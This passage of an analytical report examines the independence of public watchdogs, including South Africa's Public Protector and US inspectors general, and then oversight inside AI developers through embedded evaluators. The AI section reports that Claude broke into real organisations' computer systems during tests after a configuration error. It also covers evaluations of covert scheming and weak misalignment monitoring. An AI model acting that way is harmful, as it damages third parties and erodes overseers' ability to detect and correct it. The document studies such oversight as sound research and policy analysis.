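Chile has a well-funded comptroller and relatively little corruption, so weak or bribed auditors probably don't explain the trouble. It came from counting procedural faults, which also made up most of what the Indonesian auditors found. This is a reason to improve the checklist rather than cut the number of audits. Gerardino and colleagues suggest that auditors could check fewer steps of each auction, look harder at whether a direct contract was justified, or visit agencies that use many direct contracts.

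### Nkandla and the power to bind

South Africa's constitution allows the Public Protector, an ombudsman, to "take appropriate remedial action". For years lawyers disagreed about whether officials had to comply.

In March 2014 Thuli Madonsela, then the Public Protector, reported on state-funded building work at President Jacob Zuma's private home at Nkandla. The work was supposed to improve security, and she estimated its cost at 246 million rand. It included a swimming pool, an amphitheatre, a visitors' centre, a cattle enclosure and a chicken run. Madonsela found that Zuma and his family had benefited improperly, and told him to repay a reasonable share of the cost of the items unrelated to security.

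Zuma did not pay. His police minister wrote another report, which concluded that Zuma owed nothing and described the pool as a water supply for fighting fires. The National Assembly, in which Zuma's African National Congress (ANC) had a large majority, accepted his report. Two opposition parties, the Economic Freedom Fighters and the Democratic Alliance, went to court.

In *Economic Freedom Fighters v Speaker of the National Assembly and Others* (2016), the Constitutional Court of South Africa ruled against Zuma and the National Assembly. All eleven judges agreed that a remedy ordered by the Public Protector binds the people concerned unless a court sets it aside. In *Law Society applauds landmark judgment*, the Law Society of South Africa welcomed the ruling as confirmation of what the constitution already provided. The Treasury calculated that Zuma owed 7.8 million rand, about 3 per cent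 of the estimated total cost. He paid in September 2016, two and a half years after the report.

The ruling changed who has to go to court. Before it, an official who disliked a finding could ignore it and wait for somebody to enforce it. Now the official must comply or persuade a judge that the Public Protector was wrong. This is the main advantage of a binding power, even if the watchdog is sometimes wrong.

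The National Assembly was no more willing to supervise Zuma after the ruling. Three opposition parties brought another case over his long failure to comply, according to the South African Government's *Constitutional Court on judgement on Economic Freedom Fighters v Speaker*. In December 2017 a majority of the judges ruled that the Assembly had failed to hold him to account and ordered it to write rules for removing a president.

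### The same power in other hands

Madonsela's term ended in October 2016, and Busisiwe Mkhwebane succeeded her. In June 2017 Mkhwebane ordered parliament to begin amending the constitution to change the central bank's mandate. A court set the order aside within two months. In 2019 the Constitutional Court upheld an order that she personally pay 15 per cent of the central bank's legal costs, because she had not been honest about how she conducted the investigation.

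Mkhwebane also found that Zuma's successor, Cyril Ramaphosa, had misled parliament about a campaign donation. The Constitutional Court held in 2021 that she had reached this finding by changing the wording of the ethics code. In another case, a court rejected her report on a failed dairy project because she had not properly investigated the politicians involved. Critics could therefore accuse her of attacking Zuma's opponents and sparing his allies.

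President Cyril Ramaphosa suspended South Africa's Public Protector, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, in June 2022, two days after she sent him questions about cash stolen from his farm. A lower court thought the suspension might be retaliation and set it aside, but the Constitutional Court reversed the ruling. In September 2023, after a long inquiry found misconduct and incompetence, the National Assembly removed her by 318 votes to 43. The timing of the suspension looks bad for Ramaphosa, but the courts had documented her misuse of the office years earlier.

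### Enforcement in stages

South Africa's Auditor-General gained enforcement powers in April 2019, after years of repeating the same findings. These powers apply to a "material irregularity", which roughly means a breach of the law, fraud or neglect of duty that causes serious loss or harm.

The Auditor-General first notifies the official in charge of the institution, who has 20 working days to respond. If the official doesn't deal with the problem, the Auditor-General can refer it to an investigating body or publish recommendations with a deadline. If the official ignores the recommendations, the Auditor-General can issue a binding order. The last step is a certificate of debt, which makes the official personally liable for the loss.

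This process gives officials several chances to fix the problem or correct the auditor's mistakes, and it ties the heaviest sanction to a calculable loss. It is therefore harder to misuse than a general power to order remedies. But it applies to the senior administrator, not to a minister or mayor who may have caused the loss.

### Is binding power worth the risk?

Binding powers make an office more attractive to capture. A party that controls an advisory ombudsman can obtain favourable reports, but one that controls an ombudsman with binding powers can also use those powers to harm its opponents. In South Africa the courts contained most of the damage, but the people Mkhwebane wrongly accused had to pay lawyers, and removing her took years.

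The appointment rule offered little protection. A Public Protector needs the support of 60 per cent of the National Assembly, and in 2016 the ANC held 62 per cent of the seats. Other parties also voted for Mkhwebane, but the ANC did not need their votes. A threshold that no single party could reach would have made capture harder.

Binding remedies seem worth having where courts are independent and the order corrects a particular wrong, such as an improper benefit. Many ombudsmen achieve high compliance without them, but persuasion doesn't work on a president who refuses to repay money. Where the courts follow the government, nobody could check a captured watchdog with binding powers, so advisory powers would be safer.

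Binding orders are also a poor way to settle broad questions of policy, such as what a central bank is for, which Parliament should decide. English law has a compromise for costly disputes such as the one over British women's pensions. A minister may reject an ombudsman's finding of bad administration, but must give the court a cogent reason if somebody challenges the decision.

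## Reputation and outside supporters

Political scientists have a theory that a watchdog's safety depends less on its statute than on who would object if somebody attacked it. The theory would fit both Denmark, where the ombudsman has been safe for seventy years with almost no legal protection against dismissal, and Sierra Leone, where the auditor general had strong protection but lost control of her office in a day.

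### Pinchot's forests

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) studied American departments that got their way against powerful politicians between about 1860 and 1930. Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Department of Agriculture, wanted control of the national forest reserves, which belonged to the Interior Department. Joseph Cannon, who became Speaker of the House, denounced the plan, calling Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud". Pinchot spent the next two years persuading newspapers that nobody knew more about forests than his staff. He also won over women's clubs, the Sierra Club, ranchers and the National Board of Trade, groups with little else in common. Congress gave him the forests in 1905, and he soon charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that lawmakers had never planned.

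Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when politicians let its officials do what the officials want, even though the politicians would prefer something else. He thinks this kind of power lies "less in fiat than in leverage". The Interior Department had more than $100 million to spend on irrigating the West and paid pensions to Civil War veterans in every state. But Carpenter ranks it as perhaps the feeblest agency of its time, because few people outside it believed it was good at anything.

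Carpenter and Krause (2012), in *Reputation and Public Administration*, define an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held by a network of audiences. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the Food and Drug Administration, Carpenter treated anyone who watches an agency and can judge it as an audience. He distinguished reputations for expertise, correct procedure, results and moral purpose. In his account, a reputation protects an agency best when the agency does something nobody else can do and its admirers come from different parties, classes and interests. He also held that the reputation must be mostly deserved, since the agencies with strong reputations were more capable.

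A strong reputation protected the Forest Service better than it protected its chief, Gifford Pinchot. President William Howard Taft dismissed him in January 1910 after he publicly sided against the interior secretary. The dismissal stood, though it helped turn Theodore Roosevelt against Taft, whose party split and lost the 1912 election. In 1911, officials tried to force out Harvey Wiley, the government chemist behind the 1906 food and drug law, over an irregular payment to an expert. The press and Wiley's supporters protested, and Taft kept him.

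### The price of an attack

A watchdog can build the same kind of protection. It does accurate and useful work, several audiences come to value that work, and an overseer who thinks about interfering has to expect trouble from them. The amount of trouble depends on whether each audience notices the attack, whether it takes the watchdog's side, and how much it can hurt the attacker. A simple way to write this, which is not Carpenter's own, is

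expected price = n × s × h, added up over all the audiences

Here n is the probability that an audience notices, s is the probability that it sides with the watchdog if it notices, and h is the harm it can then do to the attacker.

Suppose silencing an auditor would bring a minister 30 units of political benefit. A parliamentary committee is certain to notice, has a 50 per cent chance of siding with the auditor, and could do the minister 80 units of harm if it does. The expected harm is 40, which exceeds the benefit, so the minister holds back. If party loyalty reduces the chance of support to 25 per cent, the expected harm falls to 20 and the minister goes ahead, although the law and the committee's powers are the same as before.

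An audience can protect a watchdog only if it notices the attack, takes the watchdog's side and has the power to hurt the attacker. More than seventy Ming officials noticed the attack on Yang Lian and took his side, but they could do nothing to hurt his attacker, Wei Zhongxian.

Watchdogs also find it harder to win public support than the agencies Carpenter studied. The Post Office delivered parcels and Wiley kept poison out of food, while an inspector general mostly reports problems. Taxpayers benefit from this work, but each of them gains too little to write to a senator about it. A watchdog's supporters are therefore usually a mixture of smaller groups.

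| Supporters | What they get from the watchdog | How they can raise the price of an attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Information about the executive | Hearings, blocked nominees, budget fights | Party loyalty |
| Complainants and whistleblowers | A remedy or some protection | Testimony and personal stories | Scattered and often frightened |
| Journalists | Stories backed by documents | Publicity | They need readers who care |
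| Campaign groups and academics | Data and official findings | Lawsuits and expert criticism | Governments can call them partisan |
| Other watchdogs | Mutual support | Public statements by respected insiders | The same overseer can punish them |
| Donors and lenders | Assurance about their money | Threats to withhold it | No use in countries that don't need it |

Ombudsmen probably win ordinary people's support most easily, since they can point to somebody they helped to get a pension paid. National auditors and inspectors general depend more on legislators, which makes them vulnerable when legislators lose interest.

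### Overseers have audiences too

An overseer also has a reputation to protect. Busuioc and Lodge (2016), in *Reputation and Accountability Relationships*, argue that the body giving an account and the body demanding it both try to look good to outsiders. A sanction the overseer is formally allowed to use can become "reputationally barred" because using it would make the overseer look bad. In their example, critics accuse a politician of political meddling for wanting to hold an independent central bank more tightly to account. The Jiajing Emperor had a similar problem with Hai Rui, whom he could legally have executed.

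This helps a watchdog that is under attack, but it also makes its supporters less reliable. Busuioc and Lodge suggest in a companion paper, *The Reputational Basis of Public Accountability* (2016), that people who hold others to account often want mainly to be seen doing it. A senator can easily satisfy that wish by writing a stern letter about a dismissed inspector general, and still vote for the replacement.

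Watchdogs also hold others to account, so they face the same temptation. Busuioc and Lodge expect organisations to stress whatever critics will find hardest to dispute, and cite the spread of checklists among regulators as an example. A finding that a signature is missing is much easier to defend than a judgement that a contract was unnecessary. That may be one reason Chile's auditors relied so heavily on their checklist.

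### What auditors and their critics told researchers

In the chapter on reputation in their May 2026 study of national auditors, the OECD and the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI) concluded that a good reputation makes legislators, campaign groups and donors more likely to defend an auditor, and makes interference riskier for politicians. They also reported that attempts to discredit an auditor often came before the auditor's removal, a law that weakened the office or a budget cut.

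Most of the evidence is testimony, including 91 interviews and discussions at four regional workshops. The researchers also used a survey of 1,700 legal experts in 80 countries, 90 per cent of whom agreed that the political context affects an auditor's independence. Lathiff and Fuentes explain in *The Global Project* that the researchers promised participants anonymity to let them speak openly. The researchers gave weight to an informal influence if it came up in different countries or several people described it independently.

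This method is good for learning what people around auditors believe, but weak for establishing causes. The finding about smears rests partly on IDI's emergency cases, which all involved auditors already in trouble. Testing whether smears predict removal would also require counting the auditors whom politicians insulted and then left alone, and there must be many. A government that has already decided to remove an auditor also has good reason to prepare the public first, so a smear is a useful warning even if the loss of reputation doesn't cause the removal.

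The study gives more practical examples. Jamaica's auditor general applies transparency rules to every meeting and conversation with the people being audited, and local campaign groups and academics have spoken up for the office. Liberia's audit office set up a unit in 2022 to check what happened to its recommendations. The unit's first report, in July 2024, covered 181 audits and separated recommendations that nobody had tried to carry out from those that officials could not afford. That distinction probably earns some goodwill from managers who would otherwise look lazy. Norway's auditors present their findings at professional conferences to audiences who can act on them.

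Politicians can also use openness against auditors. Some auditors told OECD researchers that politicians had demanded working papers and records of internal deliberations in the name of transparency, so they could challenge the auditors' professional judgement.

Donors are an important audience for audit offices in poorer countries. In INTOSAI Journal's *The Global Project Findings* (2026), IDI's director general, Einar Gørrissen, said that development partners were more likely to keep supporting an office with a credible and fair reputation. IDI exists to support such offices, so it has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible.

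### John Helgerson and the CIA

John Helgerson, a career intelligence analyst, became the CIA's inspector general in 2002. Early the next year, he began reviewing the agency's secret detention and interrogation programme after the head of its operations branch reported that officers had used unauthorised methods on a prisoner.

Helgerson's report of May 2004 found that interrogators had used waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, 183 times on one prisoner and at least 83 times on another. Officers had threatened a third with a handgun and a power drill. The report accepted that the programme had produced useful intelligence and uncovered plots, but found no evidence that the plots were imminent. It warned that the agency and its officers faced serious legal and political risks. George Tenet, the director, suspended the harshest techniques within weeks, though the CIA later resumed some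 of them.

At first, hardly anyone outside the executive could read the report. The CIA showed it to the leaders of the two congressional intelligence committees in 2004, but most members had to wait until 2006. The public got a heavily censored version in 2008 and a much fuller one in 2009.

In 2007 a later director, Michael Hayden, had his adviser Robert Deitz examine the inspector general's office. CIA officers had complained that Helgerson's investigations were slow and unfair. Helgerson had also recommended that the agency consider disciplining senior officials, including Tenet, over failures before the September 11 attacks. Some of the complaints may have been justified, since a long investigation can stall the career of somebody who did nothing wrong. But by law only the president could remove Helgerson, and an inquiry run from the director's office was a way to pressure him without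 removing him.

Newspapers revealed the inquiry in October 2007. Members of both intelligence committees objected, including Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, who wanted it stopped. Frederick Hitz, a former CIA inspector general, asked how a director could investigate the official whose job included investigating the director. In February 2008 Hayden told staff that the review was over and that Helgerson had agreed to changes, including a quality control officer and an ombudsman for employees who felt mistreated. Helgerson stayed until he retired in 2009.

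The case fits the theory fairly well. The inquiry went on for months without public protest and became a political problem for Hayden once outsiders knew about it. But Democrats had taken control of Congress in January 2007, so the committees' new leaders had a party interest in defending a critic of President George W. Bush's interrogation policy. The law also mattered, because Hayden could not simply dismiss Helgerson. And Hayden got some of what he wanted, so the supporters helped Helgerson reach a compromise rather than win outright.

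### Congress in 1981 and 2025

Protests from both parties led Reagan to rehire some of the inspectors general he dismissed in 1981. Leading Republicans objected only mildly when Trump dismissed inspectors general in 2025, and he rehired none of them.

Eichenthal and colleagues, who include New York State's inspector general, Lucy Lang, see this as part of a long decline. When Congress passed the 1978 Act, most Americans got their broadcast news from three television networks. Local newspapers often had investigative reporters, and their editorials influenced opinion. An inspector general's report could reach people of both parties. Now each American gets news from a different mix of sources, many of them not journalistic. Redistricting, campaign money and polarisation have destroyed cooperation in Congress. Trust in the federal government has also fallen, so many people may see an inspector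 general as another part of a system they dislike.

The point about party loyalty is convincing, but the comparison of 1981 with 2025 can't prove it. Democrats controlled the House in 1981 and Reagan needed some of their votes for his tax and budget plans, whereas Trump's party held both chambers in 2025. Even without polarisation, a president would probably listen more to a Congress that can block his programme.

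In June 2020, an election year, the senior Republican Charles Grassley held up two of Trump's nominees until the White House gave better reasons for dismissing Atkinson and Linick. His response to Trump's dismissals in January 2025 was much milder. Polarisation was already severe in 2020, so Trump's stronger hold on his party probably explains the change better than polarisation does.

The argument about the press fits the big federal cases less well. Every major news organisation covered the January dismissals, and Martin's report on USAID made headlines before he lost his job. Those with the power to punish Trump still did not side with the inspectors general. A weak press is more dangerous for the more than 170 state and local inspectors general, who may lose the only reporter who regularly covers them when a newspaper closes.

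Personal reputation was also a poor predictor of which inspectors general kept their jobs in January 2025. One of the two cabinet inspectors general who stayed was Horowitz, whose office had angered both parties at different times. In 2019 he pleased Republicans by finding serious errors in the FBI's applications to wiretap a former Trump campaign adviser, but displeased them by finding no evidence that political bias had caused the investigation. The other was Cuffari, whom the inspectors general's own Integrity Committee had accused of misconduct months earlier. Several respected inspectors general with long careers lost their jobs.

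### What courting supporters costs

Eichenthal and colleagues want inspectors general to rebuild support by dealing directly with the public. Massachusetts's inspector general trains local officials to prevent procurement fraud. Chicago's office plans for community involvement in each audit, and between March 2017 and October 2025 it hosted or attended 848 events with 909,002 people present. That averages more than a thousand people per event, so many of them can have had only brief contact with the staff, if any, and the total is a better measure of the office's effort than of its public support.

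An office that depends on outside support may choose popular targets. Busuioc and Lodge warn that concern for reputation draws an office's attention to visible and controversial matters, whether or not they are the most important. An official's luxury flight makes a better news story than a badly designed payments database, even if the database loses far more money. The office may also avoid popular programmes and powerful opponents. Stephan Hurwitz, for example, offered advice mainly where he expected ministries to take it.

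A published plan makes this harder to hide. Australia's national auditor consults parliament, government bodies and the public on a draft list of topics, then publishes a programme based on factors such as risk and how recently auditors looked at the subject. The auditor can still add an audit later, so officials can't assume that a subject left off the list won't be audited.

Supporters can also make a watchdog look partisan. Eichenthal and colleagues urge inspectors general to give priority to poor and vulnerable people and to rebut false claims about elections. Both are legitimate subjects, and the Justice Department's inspector general did valuable work when he examined why the department had publicised an election fraud inquiry in Pennsylvania weeks before the 2020 vote. But a Republican senator could reasonably see the two recommendations together as a Democratic programme. An inspector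 general who followed them without also pursuing subjects that Republicans care about would gain Democratic admirers but lose the protection of bipartisan support.

They also recommend publishing good news. In 2023 Chicago's inspector general reported that the city's work with people living in homeless encampments was largely succeeding, which corrected some public misconceptions. Such reports can win over managers who expect only criticism, but they are credible only from an office that also regularly publishes bad news, since a captured watchdog would readily report success.

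Inspectors general who do secret work have the hardest time winning outside support. An intelligence inspector general can't hold community meetings about a classified report, and may have only the members of two committees as an audience. Those members can't easily tell voters what they are defending. Supporters of John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, needed a leak. Congress could widen the audience by requiring the agency to give such reports to every member of the committees and to publish a summary by a fixed date.

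A very strong reputation can be dangerous, because a watchdog who is too popular to dismiss is as hard to correct as one who legally cannot be dismissed. J. Edgar Hoover led the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, partly because presidents feared his popularity and the secrets in his files. During that time, his agents spied illegally on political activists.

### Separating reputation from law

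Reputation and legal protection are hard to study separately because each can produce the other. Legal protection can let an auditor publish awkward findings and earn trust, which can then help the auditor persuade parliament to pass a stronger law. Reputation succeeds most clearly when it deters an attack, but these cases leave little evidence because ministers don't announce that they decided an attack would do them too much political damage.

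South Africa's experience suggests that reputation has limits. Thuli Madonsela was widely admired, yet Zuma refused to pay for the work at Nkandla until a court ordered him to. Public admiration for her may still have helped the opposition parties to bring the case and the court to decide it so firmly.

Comparing watchdogs that work under the same law but have different reputations would give better evidence. Before a change of president, researchers could score each inspector general's reputation by how often both parties invited them to testify, their press coverage and the share of their recommendations that agencies carried out. They could then test whether the scores predicted who was dismissed, controlling for which president had appointed each one. Too few inspectors general survived the 2025 dismissals for this test, but budget cuts and refusals of access vary much more between offices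 and could be studied instead.

*Trump v. Slaughter* allows the opposite comparison, in which the law changes but reputations do not. On a single day in June 2026, it removed the legal basis for protecting the heads of many independent agencies from dismissal. If presidents now dismiss the obscure heads and keep the respected ones, reputation was providing part of the protection. If they dismiss both at the same rate, the law was providing most of it. The result would apply only roughly to inspectors general, because these officials are mostly regulators, and presidents have stronger reasons to interfere with regulators.

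Researchers could use newspaper closures to test the argument about the press. Local papers have shut at different times, for reasons that usually have little to do with the city's inspector general. They could compare changes in inspectors general's budgets and leadership after a closure with changes over the same years in cities that kept their papers, much as Vannutelli did with Italian auditors. If the offices in cities that lost a paper did no worse, a weak press would matter less than Eichenthal and colleagues believe.

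## Oversight inside AI developers today

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems hold most of the evidence about how those systems behave. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that third parties have mostly tested models from outside the company, shortly before release, although many of the risks depend on how developers use and manage the models internally. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would admit embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work within the company with access to its internal systems. Both companies already had safety teams, some form of board oversight and ways for staff to report concerns.

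Most oversight inside AI developers depends on company policy or on a contract the developer agreed to, whereas most government watchdogs get their powers from a constitution or a statute.

### Safety teams

A developer's safety staff test models for dangerous abilities and work on alignment, which means getting models to do what their developers intend. They can see far more than any outsider, but the company's managers hire and pay them, decide what they may publish, and can disband their team.

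OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set up a "superalignment" team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Within days, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

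In October 2024 OpenAI broke up another team, which had advised on how ready the company and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded a small group that had promoted the company's mission. Meta moved most of its Responsible AI team into its generative AI division in November 2023.

These changes don't prove that either company did less safety work. Both said the work would continue elsewhere, and a safety researcher who works alongside the people building a model may have more influence than one in a separate department. But outsiders had little way to check whether the work continued, and neither company needed anyone else's approval to make the changes.

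### Boards and their committees

OpenAI's board used its strongest power in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with directors. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

OpenAI's new board created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, became its chair. The committee can delay the release of a model, and company leaders brief it on safety tests before major releases. It is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

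Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives part of its oversight to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic, choose their own successors and can elect a majority of the company's directors. Shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, but only by a very large majority.

Google DeepMind took a more internal approach. It set up a safety council for highly capable AI under Shane Legg, one of its founders.

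### Staff who report concerns

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after Vox reported it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, limits how AI developers can silence their staff. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not punish a covered employee for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of SB 53. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or breach. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion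 dollars of damage, in a single incident.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on any investigation, and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it.

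An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The main limit of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who came across a problem might have to rely on California's more general whistleblower law. The protections probably don't cover embedded evaluators either, because they work for other organisations. The attorney general has to start publishing anonymised information about employees' reports in 2027, which should give a first idea of how much employees use the law.

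### Responsibilities under the EU code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further into how a company should organise itself. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and asks developers to assign four responsibilities:

- **Oversight** of how the company handles serious risks, for example by a risk or audit committee of the board.
- **Ownership** of those risks, by executives such as the heads of research or product.
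- **Support and monitoring**, by an executive such as a chief risk officer, who should not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance** to the board or another independent body that the whole process works, for example by a head of internal audit.

Separating monitoring from product development resembles the American rule that bars inspectors general from running programmes. The code also asks developers to give these people enough money, staff and access to information, to remind workers every year of the whistleblower policy, and not to retaliate against anyone who takes concerns about serious risks to the authorities. It generally expects independent outside evaluation too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

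A company can choose whether to sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The company still chooses and pays the people in the four roles.

### The White House accord

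On 29 September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The accord contained four commitments but no dates. In December, the companies agreed on dates with a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

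| By the end of | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a plan with dates for technical safety controls |
| January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene an independent committee of its board to check that it is keeping its promises |

The commitments are voluntary, and a company that misses a date faces no penalty. Each company hires its own auditor. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

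### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders study the information and publish their conclusions.

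The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Under the publication terms quoted in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto a METR report, but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers about the redactions and whether it thinks they were justified, but may not reveal what they covered.

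Anthropic invited METR to have this access, and no law requires Anthropic to continue it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR took no payment for the first major assessment under this kind of access, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture, and has said that this is not the ideal way to fund evaluation. It had listed financial independence from the developer among the things an evaluator needs. Its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

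### Four pilots at OpenAI

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-level access too. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company published principles for such work ten days later, including that OpenAI should have time to fix problems before an assessor made them public. In October, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they were worried about trade secrets.

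On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the scope of each agreement.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Scale and output |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
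| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets priorities within the agreed access, and a second study of monitoring should follow |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December, one public report |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models as they train | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

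NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees that it falls short, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027.

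Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. They can also see selected internal tests, many records of earlier test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

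Each member of the Transluce team needs approval from OpenAI, which can object on grounds of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and desks, but does not pay Transluce or its staff. Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, so the committee will get an account of the company's tests that management did not write. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

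Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The rule for conversations with employees is stricter, and Mowshowitz reports that Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI won't confirm something.

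Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### What evaluators have published

None of OpenAI's four pilots has produced a report yet, so most of the published work is METR's. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

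Several later reports examined Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on whether models could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR considered weak evidence because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

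The next review concerned misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) again agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

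For this review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not use the new embedded access. The older terms they worked under let the company veto or redact their review, but Anthropic removed nothing. METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover problems. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests, after a configuration error left it connected to the internet. A search of about 141,000 test records had missed some relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found them in August while collecting records to share with METR, the outside reviewer, and that they contained a fourth incident, from January.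 Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

### The redacted evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studies how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it between 12 August and 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

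METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reported that METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets such thresholds itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new one for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report.

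METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. It had the right to redact anything non-public from this assessment, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. The work had begun two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and wrote that much of what Anthropic had removed was open to more than one interpretation.

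On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report or the missing evidence. White (2026) accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

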